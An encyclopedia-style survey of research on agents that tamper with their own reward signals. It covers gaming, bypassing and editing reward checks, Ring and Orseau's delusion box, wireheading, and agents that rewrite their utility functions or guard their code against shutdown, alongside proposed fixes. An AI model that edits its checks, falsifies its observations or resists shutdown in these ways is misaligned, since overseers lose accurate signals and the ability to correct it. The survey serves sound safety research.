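# Agents judged by their own internal signals, and when they learn to edit them

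## What it means for an agent to be judged by its own signals

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in observations and picks actions, such as a chess program or a robot vacuum cleaner. Many agents use a number to choose their actions. A learning program adjusts its behaviour to raise the number, and a planning program picks the course of action with the highest number. Some agents compute this number themselves, keep it in their own memory, or write the tests that produce it. Such an agent can raise the number by doing the work that the number stands for, but it may also be able to raise it by fooling, disabling or rewriting whatever does the measuring. Researchers have looked for this behaviour in mathematical models, in programs that rewrite their own code and in language models, and psychologists recognise a similar behaviour in people, self-deception. Researchers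 want to know when an agent ends up weakening its own check, which designs prevent that, and what drawbacks those designs have.

An agent's policy is the rule that determines its next action from what it has observed. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number called a reward, and the learning method shifts the policy toward behaviour that collects more reward over time. A utility function instead assigns numbers to outcomes, and an agent can use it to choose among possible futures. A language-model agent consists of a language model, which is a program that has learned from a large body of text to produce more text, and a scaffold, which is code that carries out the model's written commands and returns the results to it.

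An internal signal is a number, such as a reward, a utility estimate or a self-assigned grade, that the agent computes or stores and that steers its choices or training. The check is the process that judges the agent's behaviour and produces the signal. The intended goal is what the designers want the check to represent.

### A robot and its mess meter

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates several kinds of accident with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. Suppose the designers of such a robot want a clean office and give it a mess meter, made up of a camera pointed at the floor and a small program that counts the messes in the picture and writes the count to memory. The robot earns a point of reward for every minute the count is zero.

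The robot can clean, or it can game, bypass or edit the check. It games the check by pushing the mess behind a sofa, out of the camera's view. The meter then works exactly as its makers built it, on a true picture, but gives a good score for something they did not want. The robot bypasses the check by hanging a cloth over the camera, so that the program still counts correctly but from a false input, or by unplugging the meter, so that no count runs. It edits the check by writing a zero into memory or by changing the program to return zero whatever the picture shows.

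Let S be the state of the office, O the picture the camera takes of it, and Θ the settings of the counting program, so that the reward is R(O; Θ). Cleaning and gaming both affect the reward by changing S. Bypassing breaks the link from S to O. Editing changes Θ or overwrites R after the program computes it.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, work out a small case of editing. An agent on a grid pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area, and its reward is

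reward = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the area).

The designers want diamonds and no rocks, so the right settings are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. But the agent can switch each setting between −1 and +1 by standing on its floor tile. The best policy for a standard reinforcement learner is to set both to +1 and then bring in both diamonds and rocks. An agent that has edited the signal it is judged by can therefore keep working hard at a slightly different job, and a supervisor who looked only for signs of effort would miss the change.

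The three behaviours call for different repairs. Against gaming, the designers can improve the meter, for example by adding a second camera behind the sofa. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) treats gaming as solvable in principle by such improvements, but calls whether they suffice in practice arguably one of the biggest open questions. A better meter doesn't help if the robot can replace it because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, the original reward function cannot punish the agent once a new one has taken its place. Bypassing sometimes has a drawback that discourages it. If the robot steers by the same camera that feeds the meter, the cloth also blinds the robot, and it may start bumping into desks. Giving the meter a separate camera removes that deterrent.

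Gaming is the behaviour closest to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people use it to guide their decisions.

### Why the meter is within reach

The standard model of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent cannot edit its own reward. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a textbook chapter, the agent sends an action to its environment, and the environment sends back a new state and a reward. Anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily counts as part of the environment. The chapter places the reward computation there even when the hardware for it is inside the agent's own body, because the reward defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change at will. This is a sensible rule for setting up a problem, but it is only a stipulation, and a designer who adopts it still has to build reward hardware that the agent cannot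 tamper with.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the screen and presses the buttons, but nothing in the game can alter how he thinks, so he never has to treat himself as part of the problem. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She is too small to hold a complete model of it, and she is made of the same stuff as the rest of it, so her actions can change her own parts, including her goals. Emmy is an embedded agent, and Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic".

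Their main example of a dualistic agent is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen so far, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AIXI assumes that its own policy is fixed and that no event in the environment can overwrite it.

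Even so, AIXI's reward must have a source, such as a button its programmers press when they like what it does. Demski and Garrabrant expect AIXI to seize the button, because that earns more reward than working out what the programmers want. They also consider building the button into the agent as a sealed box that monitors events, issues rewards and punishes attempts to modify it. An agent that understands this setup and aims for high output from the box still has a reason to take it over. Embeddedness therefore comes in degrees, and an agent that could never rewrite its own policy may still be able to tamper with the source of its reward.

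*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) describes a simulated world without any protected reward channel. The reward is stored as the distance along one axis between two blocks on the floor, which the agent can push like any other object. A supervising program records each new value by moving one block and leaving the other, the base, in place. If the agent pushes the first block, the reading is wrong only until the program next moves it, but if the agent pushes the base, the reading stays wrong permanently, because the program keeps placing the first block relative to where the base used to be.

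For a language-model agent, files play the role of the blocks. If the scaffold lets the model edit the folder that holds its tests or score log, the model has write access to its own check. Training can also change the check when it adjusts the same network that does the grading.

### Incentive, pressure and motive

An agent with write access to its own signals can edit them, but it won't necessarily do so. Arguments about this often conflate three claims: that editing would earn a higher score (an incentive), that training or selection favours editing (a pressure), and that the agent understands the edit and seeks it (a motive).

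An incentive is a property of the set-up. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, say an incentive for a behaviour exists to the extent that the behaviour would raise performance. *Agent Incentives* (2021) gives a test that needs only a causal diagram, in which arrows run from each thing to whatever it influences. If no chain of arrows runs from the agent's decision through the meter to the reward, the agent cannot use control of the meter to get reward. The test can rule out this incentive but cannot show that it exists, because an arrow marks a possible influence that may in fact be absent.

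An agent can fail to pursue a huge incentive because it lacks the computing power to find it. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) describes experiments with a computable approximation of AIXI in small grid worlds, where one tile replaced the agent's reward with a number around 10^16, far more than it could earn from its intended task. Agents with little computing power did not always find this opportunity, but agents that could plan far enough ahead took it consistently.

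The pressure on an agent to manipulate its own signal depends on how the agent learns. Krueger and colleagues showed this with a toy task in which a program guesses two random numbers that average zero, so the best guess is always zero. However, a guess above 0.5 for one number makes the other easier to predict in the next round. Ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the guess to reduce the present error, did not take this later effect into account. The researchers then added an outer loop that ran several learners side by side and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. The error measure stayed the same, but high rates of the manipulative guess could now appear because the outer loop could select for effects that unfold over several rounds. They describe this as revealing an incentive that had been hidden from the learner. Shuffling the learners among copies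 of the task, so that none benefited from the effects of its own guesses, removed the problem here but failed in a simulated news recommender.

Selection can also reward programs for exploiting a flawed check, even if they understand nothing about it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes several cases from GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs and lets those that pass more tests leave more offspring. When asked to fix a sorting program, GenProg produced one that gamed the tests by always returning an empty list, which they scored as being in order. In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers in text files, and one evolved program deleted the files. The test code then gave perfect marks to that program and all its peers. Because the peers gained just as much, the deletion gave the program little or no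 advantage over them, so this case is weaker evidence of selection for editing than it first appears.

Motive is the hardest of the three to define. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives a definition that can be tested by experiment. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent were it guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and Alice's car burns with it. Bob would leave the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, but he would still light the fire if the car were going to burn anyway. He therefore intends the payment but not the loss of the car.

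Suppose that the robot wipes a block of memory and the mess count goes to zero. To test whether the zero was its reason, suppose the count would have read zero even if the robot had left the memory alone. If leaving the memory alone would then be just as good for the robot, the zero was its reason. If it would still wipe the block, it may have had another reason, such as needing the space for a new floor plan. This definition depends on what the agent believes, which nobody can observe directly, but Ward and colleagues also give a version based only on behaviour. The two versions agree for an agent that stays optimal when its surroundings change and adapts only to gain utility.

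Any two of the three can hold without the remaining one:

- No motive: a loose connector resets the count whenever the robot bangs into a door frame. Banging pays, and training strengthens it. The robot has no representation of the connector or of the meter.
- No pressure: the meter stayed locked all through training, so no edit ever occurred and training could not reinforce one. In the office someone leaves it unlocked. The robot, which plans ahead and has a description of its own hardware, works out that a zero in memory brings reward, and writes it.
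- No incentive: training favoured editing on a robot with open memory, and the robot learned what the edit was for. The engineers then install a meter that restores itself at once. Editing gains nothing now, but the robot believes otherwise and keeps trying.

Several of these explanations could explain a single tampered meter. Telling them apart requires an intervention, such as changing the training method or guaranteeing the zero and watching what the robot does.

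### Reward hacking, wireheading and self-modification

Existing terms do not map neatly onto gaming, bypassing and editing. Amodei and colleagues use reward hacking for any solution that satisfies the letter of an objective but violates its spirit, and wireheading for the special case in which the agent tampers with the physical implementation of its reward. The name wireheading comes from experiments on rats with electrodes in their brains. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, describe wireheading as shortcutting the reward sensor. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) also treats wireheading as a form of reward hacking, but extends it to interference with how rewards are observed. Majha and colleagues instead treat wireheading and specification gaming as separate classes, and conjecture that these are the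 only ways an agent's goals can diverge from its designers'.

Applied to the robot, three of these schemes give the following labels.

| The robot's act | Amodei and colleagues | Everitt and colleagues | Majha and colleagues | Gaming, bypassing or editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes mess behind the sofa | reward hacking | gaming | specification gaming | gaming |
| Covers the camera | reward hacking | tampering with the reward function's input | wireheading | bypassing |
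| Rewrites the count or the program | reward hacking, of the wireheading kind | tampering with the reward function | wireheading | editing |

The terms are most ambiguous in the middle row. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes an agent that is supposed to water tomatoes but can instead get maximal reward by standing in a spot that alters its own observations. The paper calls this reward gaming, while Majha and colleagues would call it wireheading. Even Everitt and colleagues, who separate tampering from gaming, concede that tampering with the input is a kind of gaming. The "delusion box", an older thought experiment about an agent that can falsify its own observations, is ambiguous in the same way.

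Reward hacking here covers all three behaviours. Wireheading means raising a reward or utility signal by interfering with how it is measured, so it includes bypassing and editing but not gaming. Self-modification is a separate notion, meaning an action by which an agent changes its own future policy, goals or code. A robot that rewrites its route planner modifies itself without changing its check. If the mess meter hung on the office wall, the robot could edit its check without modifying itself.

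## An agent that can falsify its own observations

A cloth over the camera gives the cleaning robot only one false input. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) describes an agent that can feed itself any input. They used it to ask which kinds of agent would deceive themselves, and most later proposals for preventing self-deception start from their answer.

### The delusion box

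Ring and Orseau split the agent's surroundings into an inner environment, which is the actual world, and a delusion box that sits between that world and the agent. At each step, the box applies a function d to the inner environment's observation and passes the result to the agent. Each of the agent's actions includes both a program that defines d and an ordinary action for the inner environment. At the start, d returns every observation unchanged. The inner environment has no access to the program, so nothing in it reacts to the agent's use of the box. The agent doesn't know about the box in advance and must discover it by exploring.

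Ring and Orseau put four agents in this position. All are versions of AIXI that maximise expected utility using a prior ρ over possible environments. They differ in what counts as utility and in which future steps matter.

| Agent | Utility after a history h | Steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | the latest reward, between 0 and 1 | the next m steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when its observations meet the goal, otherwise 0 | each step half as much as the one before |
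| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicts its next observation correctly, otherwise 0 | the next m steps, equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h), which rises as the history rules out more environments | only the step m steps ahead |

The reward-seeking agent receives its reward as one component of each observation. It programs the box to overwrite that component with 1 and leave the rest unchanged, so it loses no information about the world. Ring and Orseau compare this to human drug use, except that the agent can still reason.

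The goal-seeking agent needs to see a sequence of observations that meets its goal, and the box can show it the shortest one. Each extra step halves the value of success, so faking the observations can be worth more than doing a longer task, even if the agent doubts that the box exists. Suppose the fake takes three steps and the real task takes six. Using the box is worth at least P × 1/8, where P is the agent's probability that the box exists, and doing the task is worth at most 1/64. The agent therefore uses the box if P exceeds 1/8.

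The prediction-seeking agent can make the box output something trivially predictable, and it is likely to do so before it understands the world. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half, by weight, of the environments the agent still considers possible, so it needs few errors to reach a hypothesis with high prior probability. "There is a box" is more probable than any complete description of a world with a box in it, so the agent becomes confident about the box first. It then uses the box to replace its observations of the world, which might cause it more errors, with predictable ones.

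The knowledge-seeking agent gains most from observations that it could not foresee. From a box that plays back its own program, it can learn only that the box exists, whereas it can keep ruling out rival hypotheses by observing the inner environment. It therefore has a reason not to alter its observations. The argument is for an idealised version of the agent that plans with full knowledge of its environment. It concludes that this version will not use the box consistently, though it may still use it sometimes.

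Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeker may be the best design for artificial general intelligence. Hibbard objects in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) that the knowledge-seeker's utility function is too specialised, because designers want a method that works for agents with other jobs. For example, a knowledge-seeking robot would clean the office only if it learned something by cleaning.

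### How sure the reward-seeker must be

The reward-seeker has to weigh the box against the chance that it doesn't exist. Hibbard restates the argument as two bounds on the average reward per step. P is again the probability that the box exists, and r is the average reward the agent expects from honest behaviour in a world with a box.

value of using the box ≥ P

value of not using it ≤ rP + (1 − P)

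The first bound holds because a working box gives a reward of 1 and a failed attempt to use one gives at least 0. The second assumes the honest agent gets r if the box exists and the maximum, 1, if it does not. The agent must prefer the box when P > rP + (1 − P), which rearranges to P > 1/(2 − r).

For r = 0.7, the threshold is 1/1.3, or about 0.77. At P = 0.5, the bounds are 0.5 and 0.85, which don't determine whether the box is better. At P = 0.9, they are 0.9 and 0.73, so the box is better.

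The agent may well switch sooner, because the second bound assumes a high reward for honest behaviour. If honest behaviour earns a reward of 0.7 whether or not a box exists, the threshold falls to 0.7. Increasing the reward for honest behaviour raises the threshold, to about 0.99 when r is 0.99, but it stays below 1 for any r below 1. Hibbard notes that exploration can bring P as close to 1 as necessary, and that Ring and Orseau's arguments, though written formally, are not complete proofs. Their arguments apply to agents defined as maximising future reward, and whether training produces such agents is a separate question.

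A deluded agent may still be active in the world. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment overwrite the agent's code. In one case, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" that always sets the box to output zero. The reward-seeker can give itself a reward of 1 at every step as long as its code stays intact, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker face a harder choice, because using the box blinds them to threats. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeker might first find a safe state, by hiding or eliminating threats, and only then turn on the box.

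### Scoring histories instead of rewards

One repair, which Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011, is to take the reward out of the agent's objective. His observation-utility maximizer has a utility function over histories of interaction and applies it directly to each future it considers, so it never has to predict what a reward device will output. The agent uses its current utility function to score even futures in which the device is broken, so the broken device adds nothing to the score. Demski and Garrabrant remark that a reward-seeker will work against each defence its designers try, whereas this change of design makes the problem vanish.

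The change removes the reason to edit the reward device. Whether it also removes the reason to use a delusion box depends on the utility function's inputs. If the only inputs are observations, the agent is Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker, which does use the box. *Stable Pointers to Value II*, an essay by Abram Demski, gives a more practical example. Engineers train a network to recognise successful bridge-building from camera images and use its output to guide the agent. The agent can make the network report success by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its own camera. The engineers can add such videos to the training data as negative examples, but they cannot list every trick of this kind in advance, especially if the agent keeps learning while the network stays fixed.

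A utility function that also takes the agent's actions as input has more information, because the agent's choice of program for the box is itself an action. Everitt and colleagues show that if some fixed policy reliably does the task, there is a function of the full history that rewards the task and not the delusion. The function in their proof rewards the agent for following that policy. In one of their grid worlds, it gives a reward only if the agent steps up, steps right and then stops. They concede that a designer who could write such a function would find it easier to program the policy directly. Designers need a function that identifies a finished task however the agent did it, and that function has to distinguish real observations from false ones.

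Dewey also allowed for designers who cannot write down the utility function. This agent, called a value learner, starts with a probability for each of several candidate functions and a rule for updating them from experience. The designers must supply the candidates and specify what counts as evidence for each. According to *Value learners & wireheading*, the agent chooses actions by scoring each possible future with the mixture of functions it would believe in if that future came about. This creates a new incentive to steer toward evidence for a function that is easy to satisfy, since doing so can raise the agent's score. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) works out when some kinds of agent have this problem and presents an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

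### Scoring a model of the world

Hibbard's own solution starts from how people seem to avoid this problem. While writing, Hibbard cannot see or hear the family dogs, but is confident that they are resting in the kitchen and judges them reasonably happy, using a mental model supported by past observations. A film on television gives the viewer false observations, but the viewer uses them to update a model of a make-believe world. The viewer's concern for the dogs is still based on the model of the real world.

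An agent built this way computes its utility in two steps. From its history h it first infers the most probable model q of its environment, favouring shorter models. It then calculates

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z),

where z runs over the possible histories of the model's hidden states. In words, the agent asks what the world might be like given everything it has seen and done, scores each possibility, and averages the scores by probability. Its actions belong in h because it must be able to learn that some of them distort what it sees.

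Hibbard tests the idea on two small worlds. One contains a hidden bit that keeps its value for four time steps and is then reset at random, possibly to the same value. The agent earns 1 whenever its guess matches the bit at the next step. It has a sensor that displays the bit, and a switch that makes the sensor display whatever the agent chooses. During a training period, the agent learns that the display is separate from the bit, because when it overrides the display for a step or two and then stops, the display shows the old value again.

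After training, an agent that leaves the switch off can guess correctly on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. An agent that keeps the switch on cannot track the bit and averages 0.5, so the trained agent leaves the switch off. The result is the same in the other world, where the agent never sees the variable it must match and has to infer it from two others. At each step, the world has a 1% chance of departing from its usual cycle, so old information becomes unreliable and the agent continues to benefit from new observations.

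These agents have two reasons not to falsify their observations. Doing so adds nothing to the score, and it deprives them of information they need. Hibbard points out that the second reason disappears in a fully deterministic world, because an agent with an accurate model no longer needs to observe the world.

The method also requires designers to know something about the environment beforehand. They might write a utility function such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", and the agent must then find structures in its learned model that match "John Smith" and "healthy". It may find no match, or more than one. Hibbard considers a model-based utility function impossible where the designers know nothing about the environment, but expects the approach to work for agents that people build to act in the physical world. The evidence is the two examples, which Hibbard acknowledges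 do not prove anything about a broad class of agents. Hibbard also gives a separate proof in the same paper, under further assumptions, that such an agent would not rewrite its utility function.

Everitt and Hutter found a gap in the argument when they formalized a simple version of it. The state of the world includes the state of the agent's sensors, so a utility function defined over world states can still reward delusion. In their example, the utility of each state is whatever number the agent's possibly corrupted sensor would report in it, so the agent will jam the sensor at its maximum. The argument holds only if utility depends on the part of the state outside the delusion, such as the pieces on a chessboard. If the sensor's condition affects utility only slightly, the incentive to tamper with it is also small.

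### Treating reward as evidence

Someone still has to write the utility function for Hibbard's agent, which may be very hard for a vague goal such as making people happy. Rewards are easier to supply, because a person only has to react to what the agent does. Everitt and Hutter try to keep this convenience with value reinforcement learning, in which the agent treats the reward as evidence about the true utility function instead of maximising the reward itself.

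In their model, a principal, such as a chess referee, looks at the state of the world and issues a reward equal to that state's true utility. The agent observes this reward after its own sensors may have distorted it. The agent has two sets of beliefs, B and C. B predicts which state an action will lead to and which reward the agent will observe there. C gives the probability that each candidate utility function is the true one, and the agent updates C from the observed reward by Bayes' rule.

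Without a further constraint, this change of role does not help. Everitt and Hutter prove that the value of every action then equals its expected reward, so the agent behaves exactly like a reward-seeker. They illustrate this with a chess program that can reach either a neutral position or a lost one.

| Candidate utility function | Agent's probability | Neutral position | Lost position |
|---|---|---|---|
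| u₁ (the true one) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u₂ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the program loses on purpose and jams its sensor at 1. Only u₂ assigns 1 to a lost position, so the program will conclude that u₂ is certainly true and value the loss at 1. The neutral position is worth 0 under either function, so the program prefers to lose with a jammed sensor, which gives it false evidence for a goal that it can easily reach.

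Everitt and Hutter add a rule that permits an action only if, in every state it might lead to, B and C assign the same probability to each possible reward. When the sensor is jammed, B assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1 in the lost position, but C assigns it only 1/3, so the rule forbids jamming it. With an unjammed sensor, losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, which is worse than the neutral position's 0, so the program tries not to lose.

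For permissible actions, the value simplifies to Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s), where a is the action, s the resulting state and u a candidate utility function. This formula doesn't include the observed reward, so the agent gains nothing by falsifying it, though it can still learn. The constraint implies a version of Armstrong's principle that an action should not change what the agent expects to believe about its goal. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking a fridge for milk. Deciding to look inside should not change the estimate of whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should. A delusion is like looking inside while holding up a picture of milk, so that you see milk whether or not there is any.

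They also ran a toy experiment with 20 states, each pairing one of five situations with one of four sensor conditions: honest, inverted, stuck at −3, or stuck at the maximum of 3. An ordinary reward-seeker always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The constrained agent chose only permissible states, which under most settings were exactly those with an honest sensor.

The result rests on several assumptions:

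- B and C agree whenever the sensors are sound. Everitt and Hutter suggest deriving C from a few states that the designers know to be free of delusion. Two well-chosen states were enough for the ten candidate functions in the experiment, but they leave open how to do this robustly in general.
- At least one permissible action exists.
- The sensors stay sound unless the agent deliberately corrupts them.
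- The agent takes one action and receives one reward. Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences for later work.

The constraint also allows some delusions. A sensor stuck at 0 passes the test in the neutral position, where both candidates predict 0. The agent has no incentive to jam the sensor this way, but the constraint would not stop it from doing so by accident.

### Demski's easy and hard problems

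*Stable Pointers to Value II* distinguishes an easy problem of wireheading from a hard one. In the easy problem, an agent predicts an evaluating system's output and acts to raise it, so it has an incentive to hack the system. The designers can solve this by having the agent use the evaluator to judge plans, as Dewey proposed. The agent then maximises what the evaluator measures instead of the evaluator's future output, a difference that resembles the one between using a word and mentioning it.

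The hard problem arises when the designers cannot put the evaluator inside the agent because the goal is in someone's head. The agent then needs some definition of how much a person likes a plan, and Demski writes that the agent can usually manipulate that quantity, often to the point of wireheading. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of a drug that makes people easier to satisfy. An agent with working sensors that correctly locates value in human preferences may still have a reason to hand out the drug, because doing so would make its job easier.

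One proposal for this case is an approval-directed agent, which picks each action for the approval a person would give that action alone and does not plan ahead to maximise approval overall. Demski sees two difficulties: the designers must trust the agent's learned model of human judgement, and an agent that does not plan ahead may be unable to compete with agents that do. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) proposes a utility function that evaluates outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at a different time. If outcomes are judged as people would have judged them before the drug, the agent gains nothing by changing those people.

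The delusion box does not fit neatly under either heading. An agent that uses its evaluator to judge plans can still show the evaluator a video, and this need not involve a person. Demski treats such cases as a parallel problem about goals in the environment, and considers a solution close to Hibbard's. The agent learns a model of the world purely by trying to predict well, and separately learns a classifier that takes this model as input, rather than the camera feed. The agent should then reject a new trick involving a television for the right reason, which is that the plan does not physically build a bridge.

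Demski objects that the training data cannot determine which concept the classifier learns. Because people labelled the examples, the concept "situations that people labelled as bridge-building in this training set" fits the data at least as well as the concept of building a bridge. More negative examples cannot rule out the first concept, because that would take an example labelled both as bridge-building and as not bridge-building. Everitt and Hutter's agent has a similar problem, because the utility function "whatever the sensor reports" is consistent with every reward the agent could receive, accurate or not. Everitt and Hutter hope that such functions can start with so little prior probability that they never matter.

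It might help if people instead gave feedback by classifying invented situations in worlds where nobody is labelling anything, because the two concepts give different answers there. The AI system would have to explain its model in terms that people understand, which Demski calls a Pandora's box of its own.

### Errors in the estimate

A model-based utility is still an internal signal, like the reward it replaces. It is computed from the agent's beliefs instead of its camera input, and those beliefs can be wrong. Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts that the method needs an accurate model, but argues that agents with inaccurate models will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may die trying to dry their hair. This is a fair reply for errors that soon cause obvious harm, but it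 is less reassuring for errors that make a plan look better than it is, because an agent that searches for the highest estimated utility will tend to choose such plans.

Everitt and colleagues examine the input problem with a grid world in which the agent can tape fake diamonds to its own camera lens. The agent sees four tiles at a time, and a reward function that counts visible diamonds gives the highest reward when all four show fakes. A reward function that uses the agent's beliefs can do better. The agent starts with a clear view, and adding a fifth fake removes all the fakes, so a model trained to predict future observations will predict better if it tracks where the real diamonds are. If observations never reveal whether the task is done, the agent's beliefs will not contain that information either, and no reward function can extract it.

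The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose the agent is 90% confident that the world is in state 1 and 10% that it is in state 2, and stores this as (0.9, 0.1). After further training, it might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still uses the old order would then encourage the opposite behaviour. Even if the encoding stays fixed, the function may misread some beliefs as signs of success, and the agent could earn reward by bringing itself to hold them.

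An agent that foresees such a change and cares what its later self will pursue may have a reason to block updates to its predictive model, even updates that would make the model more accurate. Everitt and colleagues avoid this with an agent that plans as if its present model will choose all its future actions. This agent has no incentive to influence later versions of the model, even to protect them from corruption. Their result also assumes that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. This may not hold for an embedded agent, which stores its model in physical memory, where other programs or people may be able to read it and respond.

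## An agent that can rewrite its own utility function

Dewey's and Hibbard's agents gain nothing from a false reward, because they score the future with their own utility functions. That protection lasts only while the function stays the same, and an embedded agent may be able to change it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) ask when an agent that can change its utility function would do so. They expect designers to have trouble keeping a highly intelligent agent from discovering ways to modify itself, so they look for agents that would not want to.

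### Actions that choose the next agent

In the standard model, the environment responds to each action with a percept. The utility function gives each history of actions and percepts a number between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies each future utility by a discount factor γ for every step of delay, then adds up the results. With γ = 0.9, a utility of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 the step after that. The total can't exceed 1 + γ + γ² + ... = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

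Everitt and colleagues split each action into two parts. One part is a world action, such as a chess move. The other selects either the policy that will choose the next action or the agent's next utility function. If it selects a utility function, the agent then follows the best policy for that function. An agent that selects its current policy or utility function stays the same.

The model covers accidents as well as deliberate edits. A Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer has changed its future policy. Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification. A program that learns from experience will respond differently to the same chess position later, but one fixed rule can still determine its action after each complete history.

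The agent in this model can make any modification at any time, and it knows what each one does. The model allows every modification because an agent that declines all harmful edits when every edit is available will also decline them when it has fewer options. The model also assumes modification independence, meaning that neither the next percept nor the utility of a history depends directly on the agent's edits. Designers could instead write a utility function that punishes self-modification. But some edits are useful, such as one that saves computing time without changing behaviour, and it may be hard to write a function that permits only those.

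### Whose utility, and whose policy

An agent that is considering an edit needs some way to value the future that would follow. Its value function has to settle whose utility judges that future, the present function or the edited one, and whose policy acts in it. Everitt and colleagues compare three combinations:

- A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment.
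- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function and predicts that its present policy will go on acting, whatever edit it makes.
- A realistic agent also judges by its present utility function, but predicts that the edited policy will act.

For an action followed by history h, the three values are

hedonistic = E[u_next(h) + γ × V(h)]

ignorant = E[u_now(h) + γ × V_now(h, π_now)]

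realistic = E[u_now(h) + γ × V_now(h, π_next)].

Here E averages over the possible next percepts, and V is the value of everything after that. The subscript "now" means V is computed with the present utility function, and π is the policy the agent expects to follow. In the hedonistic case, V uses whichever utility function is in force at each later step. The paper's hedonistic agent expects to keep following its present policy, but the result is the same if it expects to follow the edited one. The ignorant and realistic agents both judge the future by their present utility function, which is called current-utility evaluation.

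Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a program that plays chess through a text interface. It submits moves and receives a description of the board and a reward. A bug also lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. A later paper by Everitt and colleagues, on reward tampering, mentions a real bug of this kind in some versions of Super Mario, which lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves in the game.

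Using invented numbers, suppose each time step is one game, a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and the program wins 60% of its games. At γ = 0.9, carrying on without the rewrite is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. After the rewrite the program would have no reason to play well, so suppose it would win 5% of its games. The values below count from the first game after the choice.

| Agent | Utility that judges the future | Policy that acts in it | Value of carrying on | Value of the rewrite |
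|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | edited | present or edited | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | present | present | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | present | edited | 6 | 0.5 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites itself. It would do so even if it won 99% of its games, because its expected utility would be 9.9 without the rewrite and 10 with it. The realistic agent declines to rewrite itself. The ignorant agent is indifferent, because it expects to keep winning 60% of its games either way.

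### Three theorems

By Theorem 14, a hedonistic agent acts optimally if it installs a constant utility function of 1 at every step. No utility function can assign more than 1 to a step, so no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), and this policy reaches that limit whatever world actions the agent takes. Everitt and colleagues worry most about a version whose only remaining goal is to survive and keep receiving its maximum score, since people might find it hard to stop. They also describe a more benign version that is indifferent to being shut down, and they leave open which conditions produce each version.

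According to Theorem 15, changing only the edit in an ignorant agent's action doesn't change the action's value. The calculation doesn't use the edited policy, and by modification independence the edit can't affect the score in any other way. An optimal ignorant agent may therefore edit itself or not, and it has no incentive to avoid an edit that wrecks its own circuitry. Its actual performance can be arbitrarily bad while its estimate stays at 6.

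By Theorem 16, if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal by its original utility function, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by that function. If the agent installed a successor that would respond badly to some percept, that response would lower the expected value of installing it, because the agent gives every percept a positive probability. Taking the same world action and keeping the original policy would have strictly higher expected value, which contradicts the assumption that the agent chose optimally. The successor must therefore be optimal too, and the same argument applies when it chooses its own successor.

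The theorem allows edits that leave the quality of the agent's choices unchanged. It also covers only the histories that the agent reaches, so a successor might respond badly to situations that its choices never bring about. And it protects the utility function but not the function's input. The realistic chess program could still hack the board program to make it report wins, which is the problem of false observations again.

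### Goal preservation and the Gödel machine

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) had already argued without mathematics that advanced AI systems will tend to preserve their goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions also pursue it. Omohundro also discussed exceptional systems that would want to change their utility functions. The theorems show that the argument for goal preservation holds only if the agent foresees how an edit will affect its behaviour and judges the result by its present goal. The ignorant agent fails the first condition, and the hedonistic agent fails the second.

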